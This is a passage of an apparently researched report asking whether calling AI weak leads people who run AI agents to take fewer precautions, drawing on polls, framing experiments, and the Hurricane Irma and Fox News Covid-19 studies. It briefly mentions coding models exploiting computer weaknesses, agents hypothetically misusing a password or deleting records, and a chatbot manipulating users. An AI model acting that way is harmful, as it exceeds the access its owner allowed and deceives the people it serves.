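One person could give all of these answers without contradicting herself. She might fear what AI will do to the country, expect it to take jobs, think it a worse doctor than her own and imagine it as a vast store of information. Her fears are about AI's consequences, which can be large even if it performs worse than a professional, because it can be much cheaper. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a similar mixture of hope and alarm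 in September. The pollsters questioned different people, so we don't know how many individuals hold all of these views.

Outright skepticism about AI's capabilities looks like a minority view in the United States, but narrower doubts are common. This mix of views matters more to the claim about deployers than any single figure. A person might think AI is dangerous in general and still see no danger in the particular program she has installed, and polls about "AI" can't detect that.

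### Judging AI by old versions

Andrej Karpathy, a former AI researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, suggested in April 2026 why some people expect so little of AI. He wrote on X that many had tried the free version of ChatGPT at some point and let it shape too much of their opinion. Axios' *The three realities of AI* quoted him and called these people "doubters", who still think of AI as glitchy chatbots and viral failures. It distinguished them from "resisters", who understand AI and want nothing to do with it, but did not estimate the size of either group.

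Users can't always tell how old a model is. Willison pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than they might assume, one whose knowledge ended in April 2024. People would expect the AI that can hold a spoken conversation to be the smartest one.

Karpathy's other reason applies even to people who pay for the best models. Progress has been fastest in programming and other technical work, where a computer can check the result, for instance by running a program's tests, and developers can use that check to train the model. Businesses also pay well for this kind of work. People who use AI for advice or ordinary writing see much less of the improvement. Karpathy gave the example of OpenAI's voice mode, which could fumble the simplest questions while the company's best coding model for paying customers restructured an entire code base in an hour, or found and exploited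 weaknesses in computer systems.

If he is right, the abilities that make an agent dangerous are the ones its owner is least likely to have seen. A florist who uses a model to write captions learns almost nothing about whether it can break into her accounts. But if she underestimated the model, it would be mostly because of the elicitation gap and would have little to do with anything she had read.

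Some of Pew's February 2026 figures fit this account. About half of adults never use a chatbot, and only about a quarter use one daily. Six in ten nonusers gave lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy. But Karpathy was generalizing from what he read on X. Testing this account properly would require asking people which model they last used and for what, then checking whether those who had used newer models for technical work rated AI more highly.

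OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines a related idea, the "capability overhang", as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. This is broader than the elicitation gap, since a bakery might know exactly what a model can do and have no use for it. OpenAI's main figure is that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. That difference in usage isn't evidence that the lighter users underestimate the product.

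OpenAI also has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, because one of the remedies it proposes is wider access to AI, which it sells. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, whom Willison quoted in February 2026, suspected that talk of a "capability gap" was a way to avoid admitting that the company had no clear market for its product. He argued that if people can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, it hasn't changed their lives. Some of them may have judged quite accurately how useful it is to them.

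### Other countries

Britons appear to view AI more warmly than Americans do. *Large Language Models in the UK*, a paper from September 2026, reports a nationally representative survey of 2,002 adults, of whom 77% felt enthusiastic about the benefits of language models and 70% were concerned about the risks. Between 63% and 70%, depending on the topic, trusted the accuracy of the models' information at least somewhat. In YouGov's February poll, 35% of Americans trusted AI a fair amount or a great deal. The British questions were about accuracy on subjects such as health and elections, while YouGov's was about trust in AI generally, so much of the difference may come from the wording.

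Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on surveys from more than 30 countries. People in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic about AI, while North Americans and Europeans had lower expectations. Optimism could reflect hopes for the economy just as well as belief in AI's capability, so, like the British figures on accuracy, it is weak evidence of how powerful people think an agent is. If it did reflect belief in capability, carelessness caused by doubting what AI can do should be rarer among deployers in Southeast Asia.

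### People who run agents

These polls sampled the general public, and people who choose to run AI probably think more highly of it than average. A national poll may include too few of them to measure their views precisely. If 5% of adults ran an agent (an invented figure), a poll of 1,099 people would include about 55 of them. Even with perfect random sampling, the margin of error for that group would be about 13 percentage points. If 30% of them said that agents can do little, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 43%.

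Surveys of businesses avoid that problem but can miss the smallest businesses. In April 2026, pollsters for King's College London (2026) questioned 506 decision-makers at British businesses with at least 11 employees, so the sample excluded sole traders and hobbyists. The ASIS International survey mentioned earlier did reach people who had deployed agents, but their answers covered how well agents do an assigned job, not what they think an agent could do with a password it was never meant to use.

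Some evidence about how people behave suggests that they trust AI too much. Morning Consult polled 1,501 adults from May 27 to 30, 2026. More than a quarter had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it, according to Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026). Those people probably don't think AI is useless.

People may also use AI while having little faith in it. In a Gallup poll of 5,075 adults aged 21 and over, reported in Fortune (2026), about 20% had recently used AI for financial advice. Fewer than one in three had at least some confidence in such advice, compared with 79% for human advisers, according to Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026). The confident group is large enough to include every user, so these figures don't show whether people use AI advice they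 don't trust, or whether low expectations deter anyone from using it.

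## Experiments on how AI is described

Polls show what people believe about AI but not whether what they read led them to believe it. Several research teams have tested the effect of reading in randomized experiments. Most found only small changes in what people thought AI could do, and none gave people an article dismissing AI and then measured how carefully they set up an AI system.

### Human-like and plain wording

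Critics of AI hype often object to words that give software human traits, such as "thinks" or "hallucinates", because they expect these words to make readers overestimate the technology. If they are right, plainer wording should lower readers' estimates.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this in an experiment with 815 people in the United States. They took seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles about either language models or the recommendation systems that services such as Netflix use, and edited each set into two versions with the same substance. For example, they wrote that nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do" in the human-like version, and "the mechanisms behind them" in the plain version. Participants answered a survey, read one version and answered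 a second survey. The researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right.

The surveys' 13 measures covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will match or replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. With both technologies pooled, the evidence favored no effect of wording on 12 measures and was inconclusive on whether AI will be as good as human teachers in 10 to 20 years. For language models alone, the evidence favored no effect on only seven measures and was inconclusive on five, and there was weak evidence of an effect on the question about teachers.

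An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people which of two invented products they would trust more, one described in human-like terms and the other plainly. Overall the wording made no difference, though it seemed to matter for some products. Of those who chose a recommendation product called IntelliTrade, 64% had seen its human-like description, compared with the 50% expected if wording had no effect. One of the researchers was Emily Bender, who had made the comparison between language models and parrots that Bregman complained about.

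### What a Bayes factor says

Hou and colleagues reported their evidence as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

Bayes factor for an effect = P(data if there is an effect) / P(data if there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are 10 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. A factor of 1/10 is equally strong evidence for no effect, and researchers often report it as a factor of 10 for no effect. They usually treat factors between 1/3 and 3 as weak or inconclusive. An ordinary significance test can't give evidence for no effect, because it may miss a real effect if the study is too small.

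Multiplying a Bayes factor by the odds someone held beforehand gives the odds they should hold afterward. For someone who thought an effect and no effect equally likely, a factor of 37 in favor of an effect gives odds of 37 to 1, or about 97%. For someone who started at 10 to 1 against, it gives odds of 3.7 to 1 in favor, or about 79%.

A large factor means strong evidence, not necessarily a large effect. The factor also depends on how large the researchers assume an effect would be if it existed. Hou and colleagues tried narrower and wider assumptions and got much the same results.

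### A text about AI's dangers

The result for wording would mean little if nothing people read in one sitting could change their answers. To test this, Hou and colleagues had another 97 of the 815 participants read unedited excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, including a claim that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The last column of the table shows the probability that someone who began at even odds would then assign to a shift.

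| Measure | Bayes factor | Probability of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on society | 147,324 for a shift | over 99.99% |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 37 for a shift | 97% |
| Developer's or deployer's responsibility for harm | 3.3 for no shift | 23% |
| User's responsibility for harm | 4.8 for no shift | 17% |
| Replacement of human work | 7.0 for no shift | 12% |
| The other eight measures | inconclusive | – |

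After reading about the dangers of AI, people thought it was worse for society and had less confidence in safety tests. With only 97 readers, a tiny shift could not have produced a Bayes factor of 147,000.

The result for safety testing is less certain. The second survey asked different questions about testing from the first, everyone got the two sets in the same order, and the analysis did not compare these readers with anyone else. If people tended to answer the second set more doubtfully, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever they had read. This problem doesn't affect the comparison of human-like and plain wording, because both groups answered the same questions.

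After people read that AI might soon be as powerful as nuclear weapons, the evidence favored no change in how far they expected it to replace human workers. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views about loss of human control changed, although such articles might be expected to affect those views most. The text clearly changed how people felt about AI's effect on society, but it is much less clear that it changed what they thought AI could do.

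The experiment provides little direct evidence about dismissive framing, because neither of the two main versions was dismissive. Even the plain one mentioned the models' "runaway success", and no participant read a version saying that the models can't do much. The participants came from an online research panel and were not selected for whether they ran AI systems. None of the questions measured precautions, such as whether participants would let an agent use a company password.

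### "They simply predict what word comes next"

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the effect of saying "it's just autocomplete". In the experiment, American adults without a computing background watched one of three short videos. One presented language models as machines, with a narrator explaining that they "simply predict what word comes next". Another presented them as useful tools, and the third as companions that can feel like a close friend. A fourth group saw no video.

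In the first study, 470 people then rated how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions, on a seven-point scale. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. The machine video made no clear difference to the ratings compared with watching no video, but its viewers felt more positive about the models and more confident about using them.

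So hearing that a language model only predicts words did not make people think less of it. However, the video presented the models favorably and described them as having a huge impact and transforming society. A columnist who calls them autocomplete would probably not make those claims.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behavior. Participants read a response from an invented model called Theta before answering each of eight hard factual questions, which had two possible answers each. Half of Theta's responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. One said first that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, and later that diving there was completely banned.

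The videos did not change how often people agreed with Theta overall, which was about 75% of the time in every group. But viewers of the machine video accepted only 57% of the self-contradicting answers, compared with 62% across all groups. They accepted 87% of the consistent answers, slightly more than the 85% average. They seem to have read the answers more closely rather than trusted Theta less in general.

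The effect is small, but it goes against the argument about deployers because the plain description of AI made people more careful. However, the effect concerns only whether they believed an answer, not what they would let an agent do.

### Telling people that an AI doesn't work

*AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) used a description closer to real dismissal. The researchers told some participants that an AI system was "unreliable" and "risky", and that it had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed. They told others that it was reliable and improved performance. There was no AI. Participants identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second, while electrodes on their fingers supposedly let the system adjust the pace to their stress.

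The 64 people in the analysis expected the AI to help, even when they had been told it would hinder them. The average of their estimates from before and after the task was about 142 out of 200 letters right with the AI on and 130 with it off. They also responded slightly faster when they believed it was on, in 604 milliseconds rather than 611. In *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish AI research center FCAI, Robin Welsch concluded that people have "extremely high expectations" of AI, and that telling them a program doesn't work is not enough to change that.

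The evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. People who had heard the bad description rated overall performance about half a point lower on a seven-point scale. This gap fell short of the researchers' threshold for a real difference, but a study of this size could easily miss a real difference. Only 27 of the 64 participants said afterwards that they had fully believed in the AI.

The team's own replication gives more reason for doubt. They gave 90 people online the negative description and made about half of them answer questions about it correctly before continuing. That half rated their expectations of the AI at 4.6 on the scale, where 4 is neutral, compared with 5.1 in the other half. They did not expect it to increase their number of correct answers, although they still thought it would make them faster. The negative description therefore lowered expectations when the researchers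 made sure people had understood it, but people who read a newspaper column are rarely tested on it.

Other studies also suggest that negative descriptions of AI persuade people less than positive ones. Axios' *Placebo effect shapes how we see AI* (2023) described an experiment in which participants used the same chatbot after being told that it was caring, had no motives or was manipulative. Only 24% of those told it was manipulative found it malicious. Participants who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and more effective.

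*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026) reports a later experiment in which 28 students used an ordinary computer mouse. They expected to do better when they thought AI was assisting it. Unlike the letter experiment, this one found no effect on actual performance, and the students didn't rate the mouse as easier to use. It tested only flattering descriptions, so it can't show what effect a dismissive one would have.

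Low expectations can make people like a system more. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a trip with what they thought was an AI agent, though a person was secretly writing its replies. The researchers described the agent in terms that suggested either low competence, such as "toddler", or high competence. After using the agent, people who had expected little were more willing to adopt it and cooperate with it, apparently because it had exceeded their expectations. But before using it, people were more drawn to agents that sounded competent.

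If deployers react the same way, dismissive framing might discourage many of them from installing an agent but leave those who install one anyway unusually impressed. The second group would risk trusting the agent too much, which the argument about deployers doesn't predict.

### Headlines about catastrophe

The largest of these experiments tested warnings about AI rather than dismissals. Some critics argue that talk of human extinction distracts the public from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which saw none.

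The catastrophe headlines made people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which stayed higher than concern about catastrophe. In the second study, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third study, which was larger, found no such drop.

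*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this evidence is about individuals, and that warnings of catastrophe might still draw funding or regulators' attention away from other problems.

The rise of about a quarter of a point is the more useful finding for deployers because it is the best evidence here that a few headlines can change what people think AI is capable of. But the question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each outcome, and Hoes and Gilardi realized after the first study that this wording mixed capability with other things. On a ten-point version of the question, the effect was not statistically significant after correction.

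Nobody has tested whether dismissive headlines would lower the rating by a similar amount. The letter and chatbot experiments suggest the effect might be smaller.

### Doubts about accuracy and motives

Some experiments gave people a reason to doubt a particular answer and then measured their caution. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When it began its answers with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They became more cautious about the system's reliability in response to its own words, and a general remark that AI is overhyped may not have the same effect.

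People's initial views of AI accuracy also differ from task to task. UC Irvine (2025) described research in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models. But in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), participants who had read nothing dismissive underestimated a system that was right 80% of the time. After working with its advice, they guessed that it got about 5.8 out of 10 tasks right. They also believed they could do better than the system, though they averaged only 64% themselves.

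Doubts about a system's motives seem to be separate from doubts about its competence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), researchers showed some participants the manipulative tactics that a chatbot was using on them. Their trust in its good intentions averaged 3.5, well below the 5.0 average among participants who were not shown the tactics. They did not necessarily think it was less competent. Articles that attack AI companies' motives might similarly leave readers' beliefs about AI's capabilities unchanged.

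### One article or years of them

Hou and colleagues favor the explanation that wording had weak effects because content matters more than vocabulary. The human-like and plain texts had the same substance, while the text about dangers contained new claims and changed some opinions. If they are right, the phrase "stochastic parrot" may have little effect by itself, and a report that AI models collapse on hard puzzles may have more. But the text about dangers also differed from the others in tone, and they measured its effect only by comparing the same readers' opinions before and after reading.

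Another possibility is that one reading is too little. Chen and colleagues call for studies that follow people over time, because a single video is a poor model of the many messages people hear. Suppose each dismissive article lowers a reader's rating of AI by 0.02 points on a seven-point scale, far too little for an experiment of this size to detect. If she reads one a week and the effects never fade, they add up to about one point in a year. If half of the accumulated effect fades each week, the total never rises above 0.04. A one-session experiment couldn't show which of these happens.

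Participants have also heard about AI for years before they enter the laboratory. Those who have heard "it's just autocomplete" many times may not react to hearing it again, even if it changed their minds the first few times.

There is one hint of change over time. Between November 2024 and August 2025, the average rating that Chen and colleagues' participants gave language models for cognitive capacities fell from 5.6 to 5.2, although the models improved over that period. The researchers suggest that greater familiarity with the models may have caused the drop, but dismissive coverage could also have caused it. Using a model can lower people's opinions of it. Viewers of the tool video who had worked with Theta's answers rated models' cognitive capacities at 4.8, compared with 5.3 for those who had not yet done so. Theta was wrong half the time, so a better model might have had the opposite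 effect. A deployer who works with an agent every day has her own evidence about it, which may influence her more than anything she reads.

Even a large change in belief might not lead deployers to take fewer precautions. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who work with AI agents, found that users adjusted their oversight according to how much they thought was at stake, their confidence in the AI, their time and their interest. Dismissive framing could push oversight in either direction, because someone who doubts an agent's reliability may check it more, while someone who doubts its capability may see little at stake and check it less. No experiment described here measured either reaction. The closest evidence on how dismissal affects precautions comes from Hurricane Irma and Covid-19.

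## Hurricane Irma and Covid-19: what happened when public figures dismissed a hazard

The AI experiments measured what people believed or which answers they accepted. Two events in the United States, neither involving AI, let researchers measure whether people take fewer precautions after someone they listen to plays down a danger. In September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, a radio host told his listeners that forecasters exaggerate hurricanes. In early 2020, one television host warned viewers about Covid-19 while another on the same channel played it down.

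### How people judge a hazard

In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on qualities such as how new they were and how much control people had over them. Two factors explained most of the variation in the ratings. The first was dread, which is highest for hazards that seem catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and hard to control. The second was unfamiliarity, which is highest for hazards that are new, invisible and poorly understood. People judged dreaded hazards riskier and wanted them regulated more strictly, even when they caused few deaths. Unfamiliarity had a similar but weaker effect.

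Dread matters for more recent worries too. *The Outrage Effect of Personal Stake, Familiarity, Effects on Children, and Fairness* cites an online survey of 1,000 people about fine dust, a kind of air pollution, in which dread was one of the four factors most closely tied to how risky people thought the dust was.

Most people learn about most hazards secondhand. In 1988 the geographer Roger Kasperson, Slovic and others proposed that news about a hazard passes through scientists, officials, journalists, commentators and friends, each of whom can make the hazard seem larger or smaller. They called this the social amplification of risk. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time but changed the nuclear industry, while radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses, causes many lung cancers and gets little attention. In this framework, a commentator who calls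 a storm overblown is dampening the perceived risk.

The framework is loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact. It allows for dismissal to reduce precaution but doesn't specify by how much.

### Hurricane Irma

On September 5, 2017, five days before Irma reached Florida, Rush Limbaugh told the audience of the country's most popular talk radio show that hurricanes were a way to create "fear and panic" and so advance a climate change agenda. He also said that storms "are never as strong as they're reported". Other conservative commentators, including Ann Coulter, made similar claims, and national news outlets covered them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate*, Limbaugh told his listeners two days after his first remarks that he was evacuating.

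Long, Chen and Rohla (2020), in *Political Storms*, looked for an effect in the location records of 2.7 million smartphones in Florida and Texas. They treated the place where a phone spent its nights as its owner's home and estimated the owner's politics from that precinct's 2016 presidential vote. They counted an owner as having evacuated if the phone spent more than 24 hours at least 100 meters from home during the period around the official alerts.

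By this measure, 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap stayed at 10 to 11 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

To check whether the gap arose because Clinton voters live in places that flood, the researchers compared people living within 150 meters of each other on either side of a precinct boundary. They found about the same gap. The comparison also mostly rules out evacuation orders as an explanation. The analysis did not include them, but neighbors that close together will usually be under the same order. Scientific American's *Why Trump-Favoring Voters Ignored a Deadly Hurricane Warning* lists other controls, including income, education, race, elevation and distance to the coast.

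Another objection is that Trump voters may simply be less willing to leave home. Long and colleagues found no such gap in two earlier storms, Matthew in Florida in October 2016 and Harvey in Texas in August 2017. Matthew hit the same state as Irma but came before Trump's election, which might have changed how his voters saw official advice. Harvey came after the election but in a different state, so each comparison partly makes up for the other's weakness.

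The timing also fits. The two groups left at about the same rate in the two days before the broadcast. The daily gap was widest on September 6 and 7, and the overall gap peaked along with Google searches for "Rush Limbaugh hurricane". The similar early rates are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because probably few people of either party leave home a week before a storm arrives.

The 11-point partisan gap was a little under half as large as the gap in evacuation rates between mandatory evacuation zones and areas with no order during the same storm. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) found that, among 807,623 smartphone users in Florida, 58% of those in mandatory zones left, compared with 33% of those in areas with no order. Voluntary orders made almost no difference, with 34% leaving. Some of that 25-point gap must reflect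 the greater danger in the mandatory zones.

### What the Irma study leaves open

Nobody knows which of these phone owners had heard Limbaugh. In Popular Science's *Political rhetoric may impact your hurricane preparedness*, Maxwell Boykoff, who studies media and environmental politics, called the connection to commentators "a little bit tenuous" and wanted surveys asking people why they had stayed. But the political scientist David Broockman told Scientific American that the design made it "very convincing" that Limbaugh's words were responsible, rather than a general difference in who evacuates.

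Broockman has the stronger argument on timing and geography. But a survey would also have shown what people believed, which matters here because either of Limbaugh's two messages could have led a listener to stay home. He said that hurricanes are weaker than reported, which resembles skepticism about AI capabilities, and that the people reporting them have an agenda, which resembles distrust of AI companies.

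Staying home was not always a mistake. Dolan (2020), in *Trump voters were significantly less likely to evacuate before Hurricane Irma*, reports that the evacuation gap appeared both in counties with an official hurricane warning and in counties without one. In the counties without a warning, some of those who ignored the alarm may have judged their own risk correctly and avoided a long drive. The study counted who left but did not measure harm to those who stayed.

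It is unclear whether the gap lasted. Before Hurricane Milton in 2024, Mahoning Matters reported a YouGov poll in which 19% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats said they probably or definitely wouldn't leave if their local government ordered them to. The difference is similar, but most respondents were not in the path of a storm.

### Two hosts on Fox News

The Covid-19 study has a better comparison because both groups watched the same channel. *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight* ran back to back on Fox News, and each drew about four million viewers a day. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) analyzed transcripts from 2019 and found the two shows more alike than almost any other pair of evening programs on Fox News or MSNBC.

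Their coverage then diverged. Carlson devoted much of his January 28 show to the virus and kept returning to it throughout February. Sean Hannity mentioned it in late January and hardly again until the end of February, when he began to discuss it often but accused Democrats of exploiting it. By mid-March, after President Trump had declared a national emergency, Hannity was treating it as seriously as Carlson. To check this interpretation, the researchers paid five people to read each episode's script and judge whether it indicated that the virus would kill or sicken many Americans.

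In a survey on April 3, 1,045 Fox News viewers aged 55 or over reported when they had first changed their behavior, for instance by washing their hands more or avoiding large events. Hannity's viewers changed theirs four to five days later than viewers of the other shows, and Carlson's three to four days earlier. By March 1, Carlson's viewers were 11.7 percentage points more likely than viewers of the other shows to have changed their behavior, and Hannity's were 11.2 points less likely.

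These answers relied on people's memories of the previous two months. Viewers who didn't want to hear about a virus may also have preferred Hannity in the first place. So Bursztyn and colleagues turned to records of cases and deaths by county.

### Separating the shows from their audiences

Counties where people preferred Hannity to Carlson might differ in other ways that affect the spread of a virus. The researchers needed a factor that increased *Hannity* viewing but didn't reflect what people thought of him. They used differences in how late people in each place watch television. If many people are watching television when *Hannity* airs, and Fox News is popular locally, many will end up watching the show.

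The table illustrates how this works, using invented numbers for the expected share of households watching Fox News when *Hannity* is on.

| | Fox News has 10% of viewers | Fox News has 20% of viewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of sets are on | 2% | 4% |
| 40% of sets are on | 4% | 8% |

Late viewing might itself affect the spread of the virus, perhaps because people watching television at home aren't in bars. Fox's popularity might matter too, because it is correlated with politics and age. The researchers therefore adjusted for each separately, which left the extra viewing in places where both were high. In the table, doubling Fox's popularity adds two points where few televisions are on and four where many are. The study relies on the difference between those two increases.

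They also measured late viewing only among households that weren't watching Fox News, and Fox's popularity only at other times of the evening, so that neither figure included enthusiasm for Hannity himself. Economists call a variable built for this purpose an instrument. It can identify the effect of the shows only if the combination of late viewing and a popular Fox News affects the virus in no other way, and no statistical test can prove that.

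### Cases and deaths

Using the instrument, Bursztyn and colleagues compared an average county with one where viewing leaned toward *Hannity* by one standard deviation more, which would put it in roughly the top sixth of counties. They estimated 26% more deaths in the second county by March 28, 38% more by April 4 and 33% more by April 11, though the April 11 estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The estimates in the first draft, from 2020, were 21%, 33% and 28%, as the Chicago Maroon reported at the time.

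A simpler comparison, which adjusts for county characteristics without using the instrument, gives much smaller estimates of 4% more deaths by March 28 and 9% more by April 11. The researchers regard these as a plausible lower limit. They think hidden differences between counties pull the simple estimates down, and that the instrument gives more weight to counties with older residents, where the virus killed more people. Both explanations are reasonable, but the direction of the effect is safer to trust than its size because one method's estimate is six times as large as the other's.

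The timing supports a real effect. The two shows differed most in mid-February. The gap in viewers' behavior peaked about two weeks later, the effect on cases two weeks after that, and the effect on deaths after another two weeks. Each then shrank. A permanent difference between Hannity counties and Carlson counties would not rise and fall with what the hosts were saying.

Staying at home explains little of this. One set of phone data showed a drop of at most 0.8 percentage points in the share of people staying in all day, and a second showed no statistically significant drop. Few Americans were staying home before mid-March. The researchers think viewers' smaller habits, such as keeping their distance and skipping crowded events, explain more.

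### Objections to the Covid-19 study

Fox News called the study "reckless" and complained of cherry-picked clips. TheWrap's *Counties Where Hannity Viewers Outnumber Tucker Carlson’s Have Had More COVID-19 Deaths* reports that the network also accused the study of ignoring Hannity's coverage in January and February. That last objection is weak because the researchers counted words in the transcripts for every day of that period, including his late January discussion.

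*Information or Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020), a post on statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, parodied the first draft of Bursztyn and colleagues' paper by pretending that economists had measured the deadliness of following certain law professors on Twitter. The discussion below the post was partly serious. The main complaint was that places differ in many ways that correlate with what people watch, and that researchers with a clever instrument can neglect to check for these differences. Bursztyn and colleagues checked a long list of county characteristics and found none that was significantly related to their instrument. They concede, however, that their estimates were too imprecise to rule out strong relationships with income or with the Black and Hispanic shares of the population, all of which plausibly affected who died in 2020.

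The parody also joked that such a comparison has no baseline, which may be the most important point for the argument about AI. The death figures compare Hannity, who dismissed the virus, with Carlson, who warned about it before nearly everyone else, so they can't show how many deaths Hannity's viewers would have avoided by watching something neutral. In the survey, the two shows moved people by almost equal amounts in opposite directions, so perhaps half of the difference came from Carlson's warnings.

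Other research links people's responses to the virus to what they already believed. *A darkening spring* (Priniski and Holyoak, 2022) surveyed Americans in March 2020 and traced early skepticism about the virus to existing distrust of Democratic politicians and medical scientists. *Prevention is political* found in a nationally representative sample that party affiliation predicted both how much risk people saw and how many precautions they took. These findings seriously complicate comparisons between Fox News viewers and everyone else, but matter less when both audiences are conservative and watch the same channel. Bursztyn and colleagues also mention two studies of Fox News as a whole. One found a significant effect on death rates, and the other found an effect too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

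### How much perceived risk changes behavior

The evidence from both events connects public talk to behavior without measuring belief. Laboratory research fills part of that gap. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran, Harris and Epton, 2014) pooled experiments that had succeeded in making people feel more at risk, and examined what those people then intended or did. This comes close to testing the third of the four links, from belief to precaution.

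They expressed the effects as a standardized difference:

d = (average in the warned group − average in the comparison group) / standard deviation

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The last column below shows each result in more concrete terms, assuming that half of the comparison group takes a given precaution and that people's inclination to take it follows a bell curve.

| Outcome | d | Share of warned group taking the precaution |
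|---|---|---|
| Intention, all experiments | 0.31 | 62% |
| Behavior, all experiments | 0.23 | 59% |
| Intention, when confidence also rose | 0.98 | 84% |
| Behavior, when confidence also rose | 0.45 | 67% |

"Confidence" here covers two beliefs: that the precaution works and that one can carry it out. Raising both along with perceived risk about doubled the effect on behavior. By the same conversion, the difference between 34% and 45% in the Irma study corresponds to a *d* of about 0.29, which is roughly consistent with the experiments.

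These averages probably overstate how well warnings work, because Sheeran and colleagues left out experiments that failed to make people feel more at risk. *Do interventions containing risk messages increase risk appraisal*, a later review of vaccination trials, included such experiments and found that risk messages raised people's sense of risk only slightly and had no clear effect on whether they got vaccinated. Outside the laboratory, *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* found that Gulf Coast residents who saw a high risk from wind or storm surge were more likely to evacuate. But people in mobile homes were also more likely to evacuate, and they had good reason both to worry and to leave.

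All of the pooled experiments raised perceived risk, but the argument about deployers concerns lowering it. The effect may not be the same size in reverse. Someone who was never going to take a precaution can't be dissuaded from taking it, and most small deployers may be in that position.

The finding about confidence suggests that people may also be careless because they don't know how to protect themselves. A shop owner who learns that her agent could delete her records may still do nothing if she doesn't know how to restrict its access. This might help explain why users in the *Are You Sure?* experiment who knew a task was risky acted no more safely.

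### Storms, viruses and AI agents

Together, the two events are good evidence that dismissive talk sometimes affects what people do. They are weaker evidence that it affects deployers, whose situation differs from a Floridian's in Irma's path.

One difference between these cases and AI is how much people trust the source. Bursztyn and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which regular cable news viewers had to guess a statistic, such as the unemployment rate on a past date, and could first choose a clip to help them. About 75% of Fox News viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers picked an opinion show over a news program, and raising the prize for a right answer from $10 to $100 did not change their choices. These viewers relied on their hosts for facts. A small deployer may have no such trusted figure telling her that AI is weak. She has probably heard that claim from strangers online, alongside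 advertisements claiming the opposite.

A hurricane also hits people who doubted the forecast, whereas someone who thinks AI is useless can choose not to deploy it. The argument therefore applies only to people who think AI is too weak to do harm but useful enough to deploy, which is a more specific belief than doubting a forecast.

Slovic's work suggests that a deployer might be careless even if she had never read a dismissive article about AI. An assistant that she chose, uses every day and believes she can switch off has almost none of the qualities that produce dread. She also benefits from it, and Slovic and his colleagues later found that people who see large benefits in a technology tend to see small risks in it.

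Some of the comparison carries over to AI agents. Evacuating is expensive and tiresome, so Limbaugh was offering people a reason to avoid something they didn't want to do. Setting up a separate account with limited permissions for an agent is tiresome too. Viewers of *Hannity* knew almost nothing about the virus in February 2020, which probably left them open to persuasion, and many people installing their first agent know about as little about agents. Hannity's influence faded within weeks once he changed his tone, but a deployer may set her agent's permissions once and never review them, so even a brief misjudgment could have lasting effects.

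The largest difference from the hurricane case is that a deployer can test the system. She can give the agent a copy of her files and watch what it does, whereas people in Florida had no way to test Irma before it arrived. But because of the elicitation gap, her test may not bring out everything the agent can do, so the result may seem to confirm what the columnists told her.

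## Trials in medicine and biology: non-experts get less from a model than it can give

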